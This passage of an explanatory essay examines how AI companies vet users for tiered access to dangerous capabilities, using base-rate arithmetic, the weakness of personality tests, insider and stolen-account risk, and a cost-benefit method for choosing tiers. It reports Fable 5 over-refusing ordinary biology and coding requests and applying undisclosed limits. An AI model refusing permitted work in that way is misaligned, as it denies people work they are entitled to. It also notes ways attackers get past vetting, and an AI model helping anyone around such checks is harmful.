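|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks, building attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
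| Main checks | Identity, description of the work, account security | Also proof of real testing work, and staff background checks | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must prove their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, student cards and digital IDs. Organisations also give their business registration number. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, and people review cases its software flags. Approval for security work loosens only the hacking safeguards, and biologists apply to a separate programme.

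OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher levels for people who do more to prove they are defenders. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest levels. Organisations must use the scheme only for authorised, defensive work and report any suspected unauthorised use at once. They must also cover the cost of third parties' claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse.

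### The arithmetic of a rare trait

Suppose a million people apply for access and one in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 100 malicious people and 999,900 innocent ones. A check that catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent would flag 90 malicious people and 9,999 innocent ones, so under 1 per cent of the people it flags would be malicious.

Because malicious people are rare, someone who fails even such an accurate check is probably innocent. Many people would guess that the person is probably malicious, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, the same check would flag 9,000 malicious people and 9,900 innocent ones, so nearly half of those flagged would be malicious.

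A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's, meaning that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the other. The company can use the two checks leniently, by refusing only people who fail both, or strictly, by refusing anyone who fails either. The table assumes both checks are equally accurate.

| Rule | Malicious people refused | Malicious people admitted | Innocent people refused | Malicious share of those refused |
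|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks, lenient | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks, strict | 99 | 1 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

The lenient rule spares almost all the innocent people but nearly doubles the number of malicious people who get in. Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access include both kinds of rule. An established testing firm needs only one of four proofs, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a real security programme, that someone in charge authorises each test in advance, and that the team is competent.

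Real checks are rarely independent. A researcher with no employer may fail both a check on business registration and a check on professional references. If 30 per cent of the innocent people who failed the first check also failed the second, the lenient rule would refuse about 3,000 innocent people instead of 100, and under 3 per cent of those refused would be malicious. Zhang describes the common comparison of layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The holes are likely to line up when two checks rely on the same clue, so a malicious user who passes one will probably pass the other.

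Anthropic lets people it has turned down apply again after seven days. If each application were an independent test, an innocent person would almost certainly get in by the second try, and a malicious person with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 65 per cent chance of getting in within ten tries. Keeping a record of why it refused someone would help the company stop malicious people from getting in by reapplying.

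### Why personality tests are unsuitable

Neither company lists a personality test among its requirements. A sadism or spite questionnaire would work poorly for vetting because applicants can see which answers would get them refused. These questionnaires work in research partly because respondents have little reason to lie. A malicious applicant would lie to get access, so the test would mostly catch honest people with unpleasant thoughts.

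Screening would also flag far too many people. Going by the D16 data, refusing everyone who would like to make some people suffer would turn away about one applicant in six. A stricter cut-off would still refuse mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 in a million applicants were malicious, and the company refused the top 5 per cent of scorers. Even if that group included half of the malicious applicants, which is generous given how weakly scores predict even stated willingness to harm, the company would refuse 50 malicious people and about 50,000 innocent ones. It would still admit many fraudsters and fanatics, who needn't be sadistic or spiteful.

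A single cut-off score would exclude men and young people more often, because they tend to score higher on spite, and a poorly translated questionnaire could disadvantage some nationalities. The company would also hold a record of who had admitted to cruel wishes, and a leak could ruin those people's careers even though they had done nothing wrong.

### Better evidence

Credentials are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and proof of recent work. These requirements show competence, not good intentions. But meeting them takes time, which may deter the many would-be attackers who, by Righetti's estimates, would give up within a year. A patient criminal could still buy an old company or pay a qualified person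 to apply.

When an institution sponsors applicants, people who know them help with the screening. Under a plan for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. Colleagues may notice things that no form would reveal, but one successful application admits a whole group. Red Team Access also relies on employers for background checks, which Anthropic asks organisations to confirm they have in place. Such checks can't identify somebody who has never committed an offence.

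Companies can also assess the project instead of the person. Anthropic, for example, has a biosecurity assessment for scientists who apply for free research credits. This would catch an openly dangerous proposal, but not one in which the applicant lied about the project.

Logging and usage limits work after a person has been given access. A log lets investigators trace an attack to an account, which deters people who fear punishment. Usage limits help most with crimes that need many attempts. If a limit cuts a fraudster's automated attempts from 400 a year to 40, the expected harm falls by 90%. The same limit would do little to stop someone who needs one good answer about a weapon.

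Conduct may be the strongest evidence, because some acts are extremely rare among innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious, and half of them, but only one innocent user in 100,000, try to use the model against a system they have no permission to test. That would flag 50 malicious people and ten innocent ones, so 83 per cent of those flagged would be malicious, a far higher share than any questionnaire achieves. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows for graded responses to suspected violations, from a warning or slower service to a ban, so the company can act on weaker evidence without banning everyone it suspects.

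But providers can judge users' conduct only after giving them access, and some dangerous work looks innocent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. It warns that sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and experts

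In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for years at an army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, the killer had expert credentials, a respectable employer and a legitimate reason to handle the bacteria, and would probably have passed any of the checks described above.

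Anthropic has already blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant to make a weapon, but it suggests that a scientific background doesn't rule out dangerous use.

An individual expert is more dangerous than an individual non-expert because the expert is more likely to succeed. On Righetti's central estimates, giving an unguarded model to a biologist with a laboratory doctorate adds about 25 times as much risk of an attack as giving it to a science graduate, and about 800 times as much as giving it to someone in the group without scientific training. Part of the difference arises because Righetti assumed that biologists are more likely to attempt an attack.

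Even so, restricting the unguarded model to these biologists would greatly reduce the total risk, because there are so few of them. Giving it to all three groups would add about 0.049 attacks a year. Giving it only to the biologists would add 0.006, about an eighth as many, even if vetting caught no malicious biologists. This assumes that nobody else gets dangerous help, which depends on the general version's safeguards and on how well the biologists protect their accounts.

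Stolen accounts can outnumber malicious insiders. If one in 10,000 members is malicious, a scheme with 10,000 members has one insider. If thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year, they add ten malicious users whom the company never vetted. Anthropic therefore requires stronger logins for the higher tiers. Defense Access currently requires access keys to expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one, and will stop allowing access keys on 15 December 2026. OpenAI forbids approved customers to share or sell their access without its written consent.

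### The cost of refusing people

Most people these systems restrict have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, which mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic still blocked Fable 5 from helping with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for their work.

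When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions across all subjects. If the true figure was 4 per cent and one session in 10,000 was malicious, at least 399 of every 400 affected sessions belonged to people who meant no harm. Anthropic later introduced a stricter hacking filter that flagged more harmless coding requests.

Restrictions do more damage when users don't know about them, because users can't appeal against them and may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the users affected. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected only about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but it apologised and made them visible.

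Independent researchers and people in poorer countries have fewer ways to get access. An individual can get only Defense Access and needs a paid plan. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing organisations, including the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could force them to hand over their access. Those risks are real, but a hospital's security team could be refused because of laws it can't change. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders, added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, but that expansion left out most countries.

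Critics of restricting access can argue that it mainly hurts people who obey the rules. Criminals can download open models that are only months behind the restricted ones at hacking, while defenders who are refused access have to work with weaker tools. A village clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the help more than a bank that can afford certified testers.

A wrongly refused person usually loses time and convenience and can apply again, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Refused users also keep the general model, which is more useful than anything they had a year earlier. Tiered access may also benefit people in other fields, since Anthropic says waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

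The critics of restriction are more convincing on ordinary defensive security, where many people need help and attackers have good alternatives. The case for restriction is stronger for the most dangerous biology, where few people need help and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

Some people can benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic allows approved firms to offer a managed service, in which the firm's staff use the model and the customer sees only the finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced that Mythos 5 was available inside a security product, and that the company would spend $35 million on securing open-source software. These measures help a clinic that wants its systems repaired more than they help a researcher who wants to ask the model new questions.

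### Choosing the number and strictness of tiers

A company can choose its tiers by comparing what screening costs with the harm it prevents:

1. List the dangerous abilities separately. For each, estimate the expected harm from admitting one malicious user, counting every attempt that user might make.
2. Set a low, middle and high estimate of the malicious share of applicants. Allow for applicants whom the general version has already refused.
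3. Measure how often each check catches testers who pose as malicious applicants and how often it refuses genuine ones. Estimate what the checks and the wrongful refusals cost.
4. For each step up in strictness, divide the extra cost by the extra number of malicious people it keeps out. The step is worth taking if one malicious user would do more harm than that.
5. Put abilities that need the same rule in the same tier, and add another tier only if the saving exceeds the cost of running it.

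The next table does this for the two checks above, using invented costs of $10 per person for each check and $1,000 for each wrongful refusal.

| Malicious share of applicants | Lenient rule worthwhile if one malicious user does more than | Strict rule worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,300 | $16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13,000 | $160,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $130,000 | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.3 million | $16 million |
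| 1 in 1 million | $13 million | $160 million |

In the earlier example of small fraud, one applicant in 100 was malicious and each malicious applicant did $50 of expected harm. That is far too little to justify screening, so help with such tasks belongs in the general version. In the epidemic example, one attacker did $10 billion of expected harm, so the strict rule is worthwhile across Righetti's whole range for biologists, from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, if each malicious applicant makes one attempt.

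The right rule for extortion is harder to choose, because it depends on how common malicious applicants are and how many attempts each can make. At $100,000 of expected harm per malicious user, the lenient rule is worthwhile if one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, but screening is not worthwhile if only one in 10,000 is. But if each extortionist could run 400 automated attempts, the expected harm would be $40 million and the strict rule would be worthwhile at both rates. The company could therefore start with the lenient rule and a low limit on use, then raise the limit for people whose conduct raises no concerns.
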